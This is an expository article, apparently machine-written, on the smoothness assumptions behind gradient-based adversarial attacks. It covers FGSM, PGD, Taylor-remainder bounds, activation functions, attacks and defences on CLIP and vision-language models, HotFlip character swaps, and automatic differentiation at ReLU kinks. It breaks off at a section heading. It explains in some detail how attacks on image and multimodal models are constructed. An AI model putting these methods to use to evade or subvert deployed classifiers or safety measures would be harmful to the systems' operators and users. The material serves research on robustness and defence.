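# Differentiability assumptions in gradient-based and second-order attacks on neural networks

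## Gradient-based attacks and the degrees of smoothness

An evasion attack is a small change to an input, chosen to make a trained neural network give a wrong output. The usual example is an image classifier that labels a photograph correctly until someone changes the pixels by amounts too small to see. The attacker may change the input by at most ε, the perturbation budget, measured in a stated norm. Under the max norm (ℓ∞), the most common choice, no pixel may change by more than ε.

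An attacker who knows the network's weights can differentiate its error with respect to each pixel, then change every pixel in the direction that increases the error. Most of the well-known attacks build on this method, and many arguments about why networks are vulnerable rely on it. The method treats the network as a smooth function, at least near the input. Some networks are smooth, but others have corners or jumps, and a few are technically smooth but so flat that the derivative is of little use.

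### A classifier and its derivatives

A classifier passes an input vector x, such as a list of pixel values, through a series of layers. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies an activation function. The most familiar activation function, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer produces one score per class, called a logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The loss J(x, y) measures how badly the network does on an input whose correct class is y. For classifiers, J is nearly always the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. Training lowers J by changing the weights, whereas an attack holds the weights fixed and raises J by changing x.

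The input gradient ∇ₓJ is the list of partial derivatives of the loss, one for each number in the input. The Jacobian stacks the gradients of several outputs into a matrix, with one row per logit. The input Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as x moves. The neural network textbook *Alice's Adventures in a differentiable wonderland* (Scardapane, 2024) defines the derivative as the limit of (f(x + h) − f(x))/h as h shrinks to zero. The gradient then gives the best linear approximation to f in an infinitesimal neighbourhood of the point. Scardapane assumes that the limit exists, which is reasonable in a textbook, but an attacker moves the input a finite distance, and the network may not be differentiable everywhere along the way.

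A small case makes these objects concrete. Take a network with two inputs, two ReLU neurons and two classes, whose logits are

z₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1).

At x = (1, 0.5) both neurons are active and the logits are 1.5 and 1.0, so softmax gives class 1 a probability of 0.62. If class 1 is correct, the loss is −log 0.62, or about 0.47.

The Jacobian of the logits has rows (2, −1) and (1, 2). With two classes, the loss depends only on the difference between the logits: J = log(1 + exp(z₂ − z₁)). Near this x, the difference z₂ − z₁ equals −x₁ + 3x₂ − 1. By the chain rule, the input gradient is the probability on the wrong class, 0.378, times (−1, 3), or (−0.38, 1.13). Raising x₂ increases the loss about three times as much as lowering x₁ by the same amount. Differentiating again gives the input Hessian, with rows (0.235, −0.705) and (−0.705, 2.115).

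All of that curvature comes from the softmax and the logarithm. While the same neurons stay active, each logit is an affine function of x (a weighted sum plus a constant), so its Hessian is zero. A set of inputs that share the same active neurons is called a linear region of the network.

An attacker who edits images needs the second derivatives with respect to the input x, but much of the literature on "the Hessian" of a neural network concerns second derivatives with respect to the weights. For instance, Omae, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss*, bound the largest eigenvalue of the weight Hessian to learn how sharply the training loss curves around a solution. The derivatives of the activation functions enter both matrices, but a bound on one is not a bound on the other.

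### FGSM and PGD

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)).

The sign function replaces each component of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0, so every pixel with a nonzero component moves by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss were linear in x, no other change within the max-norm budget would raise it more. The increase would be ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components.

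Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on that sum. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the step changes the output by εmn. This effect grows with n even though the limit on the change to each input stays the same, so a high-dimensional linear model can be easy to fool with changes that are individually negligible. On this view, neural networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, whereas earlier explanations tended to blame extreme nonlinearity.

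In the two-input example, a budget of 0.2 moves x from (1, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.7). The logits become 0.9 and 1.2, so the predicted class changes to 2. The loss rises to 0.85, above the 0.78 predicted from the gradient alone, because the loss curves upward between the two points.

For logistic regression, FGSM is exact, meaning it finds the most damaging input in the whole box of permitted changes. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard set of digit images, and FGSM raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% with ε = 0.25 on pixel values between 0 and 1. With the same ε, a maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. Maxout neurons output the largest of several linear functions, so the network had many corners, yet a method derived by linearising the loss still worked on it. This shows that corners alone need not stop the attack,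 although 0.25 is a large perturbation and fooling the network does not show that the linear prediction of the loss was accurate.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps where FGSM takes one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference attack, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark. The update is

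xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y))).

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection back onto the permitted set. For a max-norm budget, Π simply clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. The attacker recomputes the gradient at each new point xₜ, and usually begins from a random point inside the box. (The name says descent although the loss goes up, because the method is descent on −J.)

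PGD gains nothing over FGSM in the toy network because the box of radius 0.2 around (1, 0.5) lies inside one linear region. The signs of the gradient never change there, so every run ends at (0.8, 0.7). PGD can do better than FGSM on a real network. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist PGD on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and then attacked it by changing pixel values by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. FGSM reduced its accuracy to 56.1%, seven steps of PGD to 50.0% and twenty steps to 45.8%. They also found successful perturbations that pointed against the gradient at the original image, and the agreement between perturbation and gradient weakened as the perturbations grew.

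Nobody can check directly whether PGD finds the worst input in the box for a large network. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found many distinct local maxima with similar loss values. From this they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss would do much better than PGD. Their evidence concerns what first-order searches tend to find, and they stated that isolated, much higher maxima might exist.

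Evasion is only one use that attackers make of derivatives:

- Explanation manipulation changes an input so that a gradient-based account of which pixels mattered comes out differently, while the predicted class stays the same.
- Gradient inversion reconstructs private training examples from the weight gradients that participants in shared training send to one another.
- Data poisoning alters training examples so that the finished model misbehaves, and its gradient-based forms differentiate through some part of the training process.
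- Model extraction recovers a network's weights, or a working copy of it, from its answers to queries, sometimes by estimating derivatives from differences between those answers.

### The order of smoothness

These attacks require different degrees of smoothness from the network, which the word "differentiable" doesn't distinguish. Mathematicians usually call a function smooth if it has derivatives of every order, but machine learning papers often use the word for any function without corners. The conditions below run roughly from weak to strong. They apply on a bounded box of inputs, the natural setting for pixels, because even x² is not Lipschitz on an unbounded domain.

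A function is **continuous** if a small enough change in the input makes an arbitrarily small change in the output. The step function, which jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, is not continuous. Continuity alone gives an attacker very little, because a continuous function may have no derivative anywhere, as Weierstrass's function shows. The function √|x| has a derivative everywhere except at zero, but it gets steeper without limit as x approaches zero, so it is continuous without being Lipschitz.

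A function is **Lipschitz** if, for some constant L, its output never changes by more than L times the distance its input moves. ReLU is Lipschitz with L = 1.

A function is **differentiable almost everywhere** if the points where it has no derivative form a set of zero volume, so an input drawn at random from a continuous distribution has probability zero of landing on one. By Rademacher's theorem, every Lipschitz function has this property, so the condition is no stronger than the previous one. Differentiability almost everywhere does not guarantee a useful gradient. The step function, for example, has a derivative everywhere except at a single point, but that derivative is zero. Goodfellow and colleagues encountered this problem when they trained networks on FGSM examples. The derivative of the sign function is zero wherever it exists, so gradient descent could not take into account how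 the attack would change as the weights changed.

**Continuously differentiable.** The gradient exists at every point and varies without jumps. ReLU is Lipschitz and differentiable almost everywhere, but it is not continuously differentiable because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, a point called a kink. Danskin's theorem, which motivates training on adversarial examples, states that if the loss is continuously differentiable, the gradient at the worst-case input gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that the theorem's assumptions do not hold for their networks, because ReLU and max-pooling are not continuously differentiable and PGD finds only approximate maxima. They used the gradients anyway and found that the worst-case loss fell steadily during training, so the evidence that the method works is experimental.

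A function is **L-smooth** if its gradient changes between any two points by at most L times the distance between them, which means the gradient is Lipschitz. The function |x|^1.5 is continuously differentiable but not L-smooth for any L, because its second derivative grows without bound near zero.

Theorems about attacks and defences often assume L-smoothness in passing. In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) propose a way of explaining a classifier's output by weighting gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. They prove a bound on how much the explanation can change when the input changes slightly. The bound assumes a Lipschitz network and a Lipschitz gradient, which they call standard assumptions, though they note that the constants are generally intractable for deep networks. One of their test networks,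 ResNet101, uses ReLU, so the network's gradient jumps at kinks. No finite constant exists for the second assumption, and the bound does not cover this network. The method was still stable on ResNet101, which scored 0.000086 on one of their measures of instability, while the other five networks ranged from 0.000039 to 0.0003. This is decent evidence for the method, but the theorem cannot explain its stability on ResNet101.

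*Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) treats ReLU more carefully by adding a constant to the smoothness bound. The gradient can then change between two points by up to L times the distance between them, plus the constant, which allows for the jump at a kink. The constant stays the same however close the points are.

A **twice continuously differentiable** function has a Hessian that exists everywhere and varies continuously. On a bounded box this implies L-smoothness, with L equal to the largest absolute eigenvalue the Hessian reaches. The converse fails because the function x·|x|/2 has slope |x|, which is Lipschitz, but no second derivative at zero.

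The activation function ELU has the same defect. In its usual form it equals x for positive x and eˣ − 1 for negative x. The slopes on the two sides of zero agree, but the second derivative jumps from 1 to 0. SELU, a rescaled version of ELU, isn't even once differentiable at zero, because with its standard constants the slope is about 1.76 just left of zero and 1.05 just right of it. Yet *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) lists both among "truly smooth, twice-differentiable" activations, next to GELU and Swish, which do fit that description. Smoothness labels in other papers are therefore worth checking by hand.

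A function is **analytic** if, near every point, it equals its Taylor series, the infinite sum built from its derivatives at that point. The cube of ReLU is not analytic because it has no third derivative at zero, although it is twice continuously differentiable. A function can also have derivatives of all orders and still not be analytic. For example, the function that equals e^(−1/x) for positive x and 0 elsewhere has derivatives of all orders at zero, but they are all zero, so its Taylor series there is zero everywhere and doesn't match the function for positive x. Even when a function is analytic, its Taylor series may equal it only near the point. Sigmoid is analytic, but its series around zero converges only for |x| < π.

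Sums and compositions preserve all of these properties on a bounded box except differentiability almost everywhere without the Lipschitz condition. A network is therefore guaranteed to be at least as smooth as its least smooth layer. One ReLU among many GELUs is usually enough to lose continuous differentiability, though the kinks occasionally cancel, as in ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x. Discrete inputs are also an obstacle. Scardapane observes that differentiable models cannot work directly on characters and integers. In a language model, the gradient exists with respect to the vectors that represent the words, so an attacker who finds a better vector must still convert it back to an actual word.

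### Common activation functions

Softplus is the function log(1 + eˣ). It is close to x for large positive x and close to zero for large negative x, so it looks like ReLU with the corner rounded off. The loss in the earlier two-class example was the softplus of z₂ − z₁. The derivative of softplus is the sigmoid S(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and its second derivative is S(x)(1 − S(x)). *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) shows that the second derivative is at most 1/4 by completing the square: S(1 − S) = 1/4 − (1/2 − S)².

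Softplus with a sharpness parameter β, log(1 + e^(βx))/β, can approximate ReLU as closely as one likes. It differs from ReLU by at most (log 2)/β, and its second derivative reaches β/4 at zero. With β = 10, the gap is at most 0.07 and the peak second derivative is 2.5. A closer fit to ReLU therefore requires a larger L, and the second derivative at zero grows without bound as β increases. Because it can fit ReLU so closely, softplus is the usual differentiable substitute for ReLU when computing an attack. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) uses softplus only during back-propagation, so the network under attack still computes its outputs with ReLU.

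In the table, S is the sigmoid, and Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution function and density of the standard normal distribution. SiLU is Swish with its parameter set to 1.

| Function | Formula | First derivative | Second derivative | Place in the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 0 for x < 0, 1 for x ≥ 0 | 0; none at x = 0 | 0; none at x = 0 | Not continuous; differentiable almost everywhere |
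| ReLU | max(0, x) | 0 for x < 0, 1 for x > 0; none at x = 0 | 0; none at x = 0 | Lipschitz |
| Leaky ReLU | x for x ≥ 0, ax for x < 0 (a is small, e.g. 0.01) | a for x < 0, 1 for x > 0; none at x = 0 | 0; none at x = 0 | Lipschitz |
| Max-pooling | largest of x₁, …, xₖ | 1 for the largest input, 0 for the rest; none at a tie for largest | 0; none at a tie for largest | Lipschitz |
| Sigmoid | S(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) | S(1 − S), at most 0.25 | S(1 − S)(1 − 2S), between −0.096 and 0.096 | Analytic |
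| Softplus | log(1 + eˣ) | S, between 0 and 1 | S(1 − S), at most 0.25 | Analytic |
| GELU | xΦ(x) | Φ(x) + xφ(x), between −0.13 and 1.13 | (2 − x²)φ(x), between −0.11 and 0.80 | Analytic |
| SiLU | xS(x) | S + xS(1 − S), between −0.10 and 1.10 | S(1 − S)(2 + x(1 − 2S)), between −0.04 and 0.50 | Analytic |

Nothing in the table falls between Lipschitz and analytic. The common activations either have a kink or have derivatives of every order, and the intermediate degrees of smoothness matter mainly because theorems assume them. Whether a network uses a smooth activation depends partly on when it was designed. Image networks of the 2010s, including AlexNet and ResNet, mostly used ReLU. The language model BERT used GELU in 2018, and most large transformers since then have used GELU, SiLU or gated versions of them.

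Sigmoid is infinitely differentiable, but people often list it with ReLU and the step function among the layers that hinder gradient-based attacks. It can hinder them because it saturates. Its slope is 0.25 at zero and 0.000045 at x = 10, so a neuron with a large input passes back almost no gradient for the attack to follow. Goodfellow and colleagues remarked that designers carefully tune sigmoid networks to keep them out of this flat range, because saturation also hinders training.

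Two other things probably add to the confusion. Some software offers a "hard sigmoid", an approximation that is faster to compute but has kinks because it is made of straight segments. And a sigmoid with large input weights is still analytic, but it is hard to tell from a step by eye. The slope of S(100x), for example, falls from 25 at x = 0 to 0.0045 at x = 0.1.

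## What a Taylor approximation of a network assumes

FGSM relies on a first-order Taylor approximation, which treats the loss as a linear function of the step. Let v be the step from x to the altered input, and let δ be its Euclidean length. Then

f(x + v) = f(x) + ∇f(x)·v + R₁,

where f can be the loss or a logit, and the remainder R₁ is whatever the linear prediction misses. The second-order expansion adds the input Hessian H:

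f(x + v) = f(x) + ∇f(x)·v + ½ vᵀH(x)v + R₂.

If the derivatives at x exist, both lines are true by definition. Dropping the remainder turns them into approximations. For the FGSM step in the earlier two-input example, R₁ is 0.078. With the Hessian term included, the remainder R₂ is 0.003.

An argument that drops the remainder needs four premises:

- The derivatives exist at x.
- They change little between x and x + v.
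- The step is small enough that the remainder is negligible beside the terms the argument keeps.
- The derivatives that someone computes are the network's true derivatives.

A network's derivatives can exist at an input without its Taylor approximation being accurate over the finite distance an attacker moves that input. Papers often state only that the derivatives exist, perhaps by calling the network smooth, and treat the approximation's accuracy as if it followed. The computed derivative can also be wrong, either because software has to return some number at a kink, where no derivative exists, or because a derivation by hand leaves out part of the network.

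### How large the remainder can be

For an L-smooth function, the remainder has a simple bound. The total change in f is the integral of the slope along the step, so subtracting the linear prediction gives

R₁ = ∫₀¹ [∇f(x + tv) − ∇f(x)]·v dt.

At fraction t of the way along, the input has moved a distance tδ, so the gradient has changed by at most Ltδ. Multiplying by the length of v gives at most Ltδ², and integrating over t gives

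|R₁| ≤ Lδ²/2.

In the two-input example, no eigenvalue of the Hessian exceeds 2.5 within the linear region, and the step has length 0.28. The bound is therefore 0.1, not far above the actual error of 0.078. If the Hessian changes by at most M times the distance moved, the same method gives |R₂| ≤ Mδ³/6.

A step that is small in the max norm can be large in the Euclidean norm, because changing each of n numbers by ε moves the input a Euclidean distance of ε√n. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 numbers, so changing each by 4/255 gives δ ≈ 6.1 and a bound of 18.5L. The first-order term also grows with n, so the bound matters only relative to that term. Halving the step halves the first-order term and quarters the bound. Where the gradient is zero, as at a local maximum of the loss, the first-order term is zero and cannot dominate at any step size.

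Now suppose that the gradient can also jump, so that over a distance r it changes by up to Lr + C. The same integral gives

|R₁| ≤ Lδ²/2 + Cδ.

For an L-smooth function, the error divided by the step size δ is at most Lδ/2, which goes to zero as the step shrinks. With jumps in the gradient, the bound is Lδ/2 + C, which approaches C. A step ten times smaller makes both Cδ and the change predicted by the linear approximation ten times smaller, so the relative error need not improve.

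This is a worst case over all inputs. If an input does not lie on a kink, the kinks stop contributing once the step is shorter than the distance to the nearest one. But inputs can lie arbitrarily close to a kink, so no single step length is short enough for all of them.

*Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* makes an assumption of this form about ReLU networks, but that assumption limits how much the gradient with respect to the weights changes when either the weights or the input moves. It does not bound R₁ for an attack on the input, which would require a similar assumption about ∇ₓ.

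The paper also compares the weight gradients at the perturbations found by a one-step attack and a many-step attack. On average they differ by 15.8 when the attacker may change one pixel by any amount, and by 0.00067 under a max-norm budget of 8/255. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from models trained in different ways. Measuring the gradient at only two separate points also can't show whether it jumps between them or changes steeply but continuously.

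### A kink between the input and the end of the step

The function ReLU(x − 0.1) is zero for every input below 0.1, so its derivatives of all orders at x = 0 exist and are zero. A Taylor expansion of any order at that point therefore predicts no change for a step of 0.3, whereas the function actually increases by 0.2. The derivatives are correct at x = 0, but they describe the function only for the first third of the step, up to x = 0.1. Here L = 0 and C = 1, so the bound with jumps allows an error of up to 0.3.

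Softplus with sharpness β removes the kink, but its second derivative reaches β/4, so the bound on R₁ for a single neuron is βδ²/8. This bound grows without limit as softplus approaches ReLU. The slope of softplus always lies between 0 and 1, so the error can never exceed δ, and the bound adds no information once β exceeds 8/δ, which is about 27 for a step of 0.3. Input weights of Euclidean length w multiply the curvature by w², which raises the bound further when w exceeds 1.

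The table replaces ReLU with softplus in the example and keeps the step of 0.3.

| Function | True change | First-order prediction | Second-order prediction | Bound on first-order error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus, β = 10 | 0.181 | 0.081 | 0.169 | 0.11 |
| Softplus, β = 30 | 0.198 | 0.014 | 0.075 | 0.34 |
| Softplus, β = 100 | 0.200 | 0.00001 | 0.0002 | 1.13 |
| ReLU | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.3, from Cδ |

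The second-order term removes most of the error at β = 10 but almost none at β = 100. Adding higher-order terms doesn't correct the sharper versions, because the Taylor series around x = 0 converges only for steps shorter than √(0.01 + π²/β²), the distance to softplus's nearest singularities in the complex plane. This limit is 0.33 for β = 10 but 0.145 for β = 30, so a step of 0.3 is already too long at β = 30. As β grows, the limit falls towards 0.1, the distance to ReLU's kink.

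An attacker who replaces ReLU with a very sharp softplus gets derivatives that exist everywhere, but they are hardly more informative than ReLU's about how the network changes over the attack step. A less sharp softplus gives more useful derivatives, but of a function that resembles the original network less.

### Measuring the remainder

Since L and C are generally unknown for large networks, some papers measure the remainder directly. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) defines γ(ε, x) as the largest |R₁| over all steps within the budget. The loss changes by at most |∇f(x)·v| + γ(ε, x). The paper states this bound for a once-differentiable loss, but it follows from the definition of γ and the triangle inequality, so it needs only the gradient at x. Any kinks within the budget make γ larger.

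Finding γ is difficult because it is a maximum over the whole box. The paper searches for it with 50 steps of PGD, so the measured value can be too low. For ReLU(x − 0.1) with ε = 0.3, γ at x = 0 is 0.2, but a search that starts at x = 0 returns zero because the gradient there is zero.

*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) measures the error only at the FGSM step, which takes less computation but covers only one direction. The paper also assumes that a once-differentiable loss is well approximated by its linear expansion throughout the budget. Softplus with β = 100 is a counterexample because it has derivatives of every order, yet the linear prediction misses nearly all the change.

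Measurements on a large model are more encouraging. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) measured how far the loss of a Swin Transformer, an image network that uses GELU, departs from linearity under random perturbations. On 10,000 ImageNet photographs, the error was about 100 times smaller for models trained to be robust than for a normally trained one. For the model trained on PGD examples, the mean error was 8.2 × 10⁻⁶, with a standard deviation about six times as large, so a minority of images must have had much larger errors. Random perturbations are a mild test, because an attacker chooses the direction and may well choose one in which the loss curves sharply.

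### Taylor arguments about image encoders

The CLIP model maps images and captions to embeddings so that an image lies close to captions that describe it. It classifies an image by picking the class name with the nearest embedding. Many vision-language models, which answer questions about images, reuse its image encoder.

Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, found that small random noise moves the embedding of an attacked image less than that of a clean one. Their defence adds noise of up to 4/255 to each incoming image and measures the drift (the distance the embedding moves divided by the embedding's original length). If the drift is below 0.2, the defence treats the image as suspicious and uses PGD to push its embedding as far as possible from where it started.

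One explanation for why attacked images are so stable uses a Taylor expansion of the encoder f around x, "assuming that f is smooth around x", and keeps only the first-order term. Noise n then moves the embedding by about ‖J(x)n‖, where J is the encoder's Jacobian.

Whether the derivatives exist everywhere depends on which CLIP encoder f is. OpenAI released CLIP with vision transformer and ResNet encoders. The vision transformers use the activation x·S(1.702x), a close approximation to GELU. This activation and their other operations are smooth, so the assumption holds. The ResNets use ReLU, so the expansion can fail whenever the noise moves the image across a kink.

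Even if a network is smooth, the step may be too large for a Taylor approximation to be accurate, and the paper's measurements suggest that it sometimes is. Under a first-order expansion, doubling the noise doubles the drift. As the noise increased, the drift of clean images rose fairly steadily, but the drift of attacked images rose disproportionately. The linear approximation is therefore inaccurate for the attacked images it is supposed to explain, at least for larger noise.

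The argument also has a gap unrelated to smoothness. Xing and colleagues reason that PGD moves an image along the directions to which the encoder is most sensitive, and that random noise has only a tiny component in those directions. The second point is also true at clean images, so it doesn't explain why attacked images would be more stable. If the noise in each pixel is independent with mean zero and variance s², the average of ‖Jn‖² is s² times the sum of the squared entries of J. Attacked images are more stable under small noise if those entries are smaller there than at clean images, but following a gradient uphill doesn't generally make them smaller. On a convex function such as softplus, for example, moving uphill makes the slope larger.

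The defence itself does not need the Taylor expansion. It computes the drift by running the encoder twice and recomputes the gradient at every PGD step, so it could also run on a ReLU encoder. Across 16 datasets, it raised average accuracy under a PGD attack with ε = 1/255 from 2.7% to 39.2%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 61.5% to 59.8%. The attacker in this test knew the encoder's weights but did not know about the defence. Other test-time defences have failed against attacks designed for them, so the result is weaker evidence of security than of the stability effect.

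Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, use a second-order expansion to explain why training on noisy images should make a model more robust. They present the explanation as a conjecture. Let I be an image and η Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each pixel. The first-order term averages to zero, which leaves

E[L(I + η)] ≈ L(I) + (σ²/2) Tr H(I),

where L is now the loss and the trace Tr H is the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. They conclude that training on noisy images penalises curvature.

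The derivatives exist and the expansion makes sense for the usual training loss, which depends on the probability the model assigns to each word. The three models that Wang and colleagues study have vision transformers that use GELU or CLIP's approximation to it, and language models that use SiLU, so these probabilities are smooth functions of the image. The generated text is not a smooth function of the image, because it changes abruptly from one word to another. At one point Wang and colleagues define L as the discrepancy between the generated text and a target text, and a loss defined that way has a derivative of zero almost everywhere.

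The size of the step is a more serious problem. The derivation drops the remainder because it is of order σ³ and σ is small. Yet the same appendix notes that noise in d dimensions has a length of about σ√d. One of the encoders takes 448 × 448 colour images, for which d is about 602,000, so the standard deviations used in training, 0.01 to 0.15, correspond to steps of length 8 to 116. Because Gaussian noise is symmetric, the third-order term also averages to zero, which helps somewhat. But the fourth-order term adds up contributions from every pair of pixel values, and the derivation does not bound it.

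Even an accurate formula would not quite support the conclusion, because positive and negative curvature cancel in the trace. For example, x₁² − x₂² curves in both directions, but its Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and −2, so the trace is zero. The paper also conjectures that noise preserves performance, because the average weight gradient over noisy copies of an image equals the gradient on the clean image. If these gradients were equal for all weights, noise would change the loss only by a constant and the trace term could not regularise anything, so the two conjectures cannot both hold exactly.

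Their experiments do not depend on either one. They fine-tuned the models on noisy images and 2,000 safety examples, then measured how often the models gave toxic responses to a set of difficult prompts. Before fine-tuning, noise raised MiniGPT-4's rate from 34.8% to 44.1%. Afterward, the rate was 16.0% without noise and 16.5% with it. The safety examples may explain much of the overall fall, so the narrower gap is better evidence that the model became less sensitive to noise. For InternVL2, the gap narrowed less, from 6.7 to 4.6 percentage points. These results are consistent with noisy training flattening the loss, but the experiments did not measure its curvature.

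An argument can use the wrong derivative even when the encoder is smooth. In *VEAttack*, Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025) disrupt vision-language models by attacking only their CLIP encoder. They argue that an attacker should target the vectors that represent individual image patches, not the one vector that summarises the whole image. Their proof linearises an attention layer, which computes weighted averages of these patch vectors. The weights depend on the image, but the proof treats them as constants when differentiating, so it leaves out part of the derivative.

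By the proof, an attack on the summary vector moves the patch vectors by at most about 3/√k times as much as it moves the summary vector, where k is the number of patches. With 256 patches, that is 0.19. The 3 also requires one of the layer's weight matrices to have a norm close to 1. Mei and colleagues measured 1.23, which raises the 3 to about 4. But their attack runs 100 steps of PGD on the real encoder, and they found that targeting the patch vectors directly changed the features much more, which supports their advice whether or not the proof holds.

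The attacker's objective can make a first-order expansion unusable at the original image even when the encoder causes no problem. Xing and colleagues maximise the distance between the new embedding and the original one. Distance has a kink at zero, just as |x| does, so this objective has no gradient at the unaltered image. Mei and colleagues minimise the cosine similarity between the new and original patch vectors. This similarity is highest when the images are identical, so its gradient there is zero and a first-order expansion predicts no change in any direction. Starting PGD from a random nearby point avoids both problems, as the defence by Xing and colleagues does.

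### Swapping characters

With images, an attacker who distrusts a linear approximation can take smaller steps, but text does not allow this. *HotFlip* (2017) describes an attack that makes a text classifier fail by changing individual characters. The classifier receives each character as a one-hot vector, which has one entry per character in the alphabet, with 1 for the character that is present and 0 for all the others. Replacing a with b subtracts 1 from the entry for a and adds 1 to the entry for b. The first-order estimate of the change in the loss is therefore

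∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a,

where both derivatives refer to the position of the swap. One forward pass and one backward pass through the network give these derivatives for every position and every character. A text of 100 characters with an alphabet of 70 has 6,900 possible single swaps, and the attacker can rank them all without running the classifier on each.

The derivatives may well exist, because the network can process vectors that lie between two characters even though no real text contains such vectors. But every swap has a Euclidean length of √2, so the remainder bound is always L + √2·C. Training also does not specifically encourage the loss to be linear between characters, since the classifier receives only whole characters. If the network turned each character into a single number and then applied ReLU(x − 0.1), replacing a character at 0 with one at 0.3 would have an estimated effect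 of zero and a true effect of 0.2.

*OutFlip* (2021) applies the same formula to whole words and requires the replacement to be similar to the original and the same part of speech. The one-hot step still has length √2, but if similar words have nearby embeddings, this requirement shortens the step between embeddings, which should make the estimate more accurate.

HotFlip can work with a rough estimate because it also checks results. *White-to-Black* (2019) describes it as using a beam search, which at each step extends the K sequences of swaps that have raised the loss most. Recomputing the gradient after each swap also accounts for how one swap changes the effect of the next, which a sum of the original estimates would miss. However, the search cannot find a damaging swap if the linear estimate ranks it too low for the attack to try.

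## What software returns at a kink

FGSM, PGD and HotFlip all get their gradients from automatic differentiation, a feature of libraries such as PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX. The library has a derivative rule for each basic operation and applies the chain rule backwards from the loss. If every operation is smooth, the result is the true gradient up to rounding error. ReLU has no derivative at zero, but the library has to return some number there, and all three libraries return 0.

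People who attack ReLU networks seldom worry about this number, because kinks seem too rare for an attack ever to land on one.

### The measure-zero argument

A ReLU network is Lipschitz on a box of inputs, so by Rademacher's theorem the inputs where it has no derivative form a set of measure zero (zero volume). A first-layer neuron with weights w and bias b has its kink where w·x + b = 0, which is a line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in general. Deeper neurons add pieces of other hyperplanes. There are finitely many pieces, so a point drawn uniformly from the box misses them all with probability one.

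Mądry and colleagues used Danskin's theorem to defend PGD training, even though ReLU and max-pooling break its assumptions. They reasoned that the gradient's discontinuities have measure zero, so training should never encounter them.

Rademacher's theorem guarantees that a derivative exists at almost every input, but this alone does not justify that conclusion. The theorem does not guarantee that software returns the derivative, or that one exists at any particular input. Digital images are also not drawn from a continuous distribution. Each colour channel has 256 possible values, so there are finitely many images of a given size, and the set of all of them has measure zero, just like the set of inputs where the derivative may not exist.

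*On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions* (Lee, Yu and colleagues, 2020) examined the gap between a derivative existing and software computing it. Let f(x) = 1/2 for every x, and let g(y) = ReLU(y − 1/2) + 1/2. Both functions have derivatives almost everywhere, and so does g(f(x)), which is constant. But f maps every input to 1/2, where g has its kink, so the chain rule requires a derivative of g that doesn't exist. Software still gets the right answer because it multiplies whatever it returns for the derivative of g by the derivative of f, which is 0.

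Their other counterexamples are worse. One uses the Cantor function, which rises continuously from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere. In this example, f has slope zero on a set of positive measure, but g(f(x)) has a nonzero slope there. The chain rule multiplies the slope of g by zero, so the result is wrong on that whole set whatever number a library returns for g.

Lee and colleagues proved that automatic differentiation returns the true derivative at almost every input if the program consists of analytic pieces whose boundaries are also given by analytic functions. Nearly all networks in use meet this condition.

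### Different programs for the same function

At the remaining inputs, the result depends on how the code expresses the function. *A mathematical model for automatic differentiation in machine learning* (Bolte and Pauwels, 2020) demonstrates this in TensorFlow with the identity ReLU(t) = ReLU(−t) + t. TensorFlow sets ReLU′(0) to 0, so at t = 0 it returns a derivative of 0 for the left-hand side and −1 × 0 + 1 = 1 for the right-hand side.

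| Program | Function it computes | True derivative at 0 | Returned derivative at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(t) | ReLU | none | 0 |
| ReLU(−t) + t | ReLU | none | 1 |
| Average of the two programs above | ReLU | none | 1/2 |
| ReLU(−t) + t − ReLU(t) | 0 for every t | 0 | 1 |
| t − [ReLU(−t) + t − ReLU(t)] | t | 1 | 0 |

The software returns the wrong derivative for the last two functions even though they have no kink. An attacker who started at t = 0 and followed the gradient the software returns for the last program would stay there, although the function rises with slope 1. Bolte and Pauwels call such a point an artificial critical point.

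A programmer can change the returned derivative at any chosen input, without changing the function, by adding shifted copies of the fourth program. A defender could in principle use this to make a network return a zero gradient at a list of known images. This would be a simple form of gradient masking, but PGD's random start would defeat it.

### Clarke subdifferentials and conservative gradients

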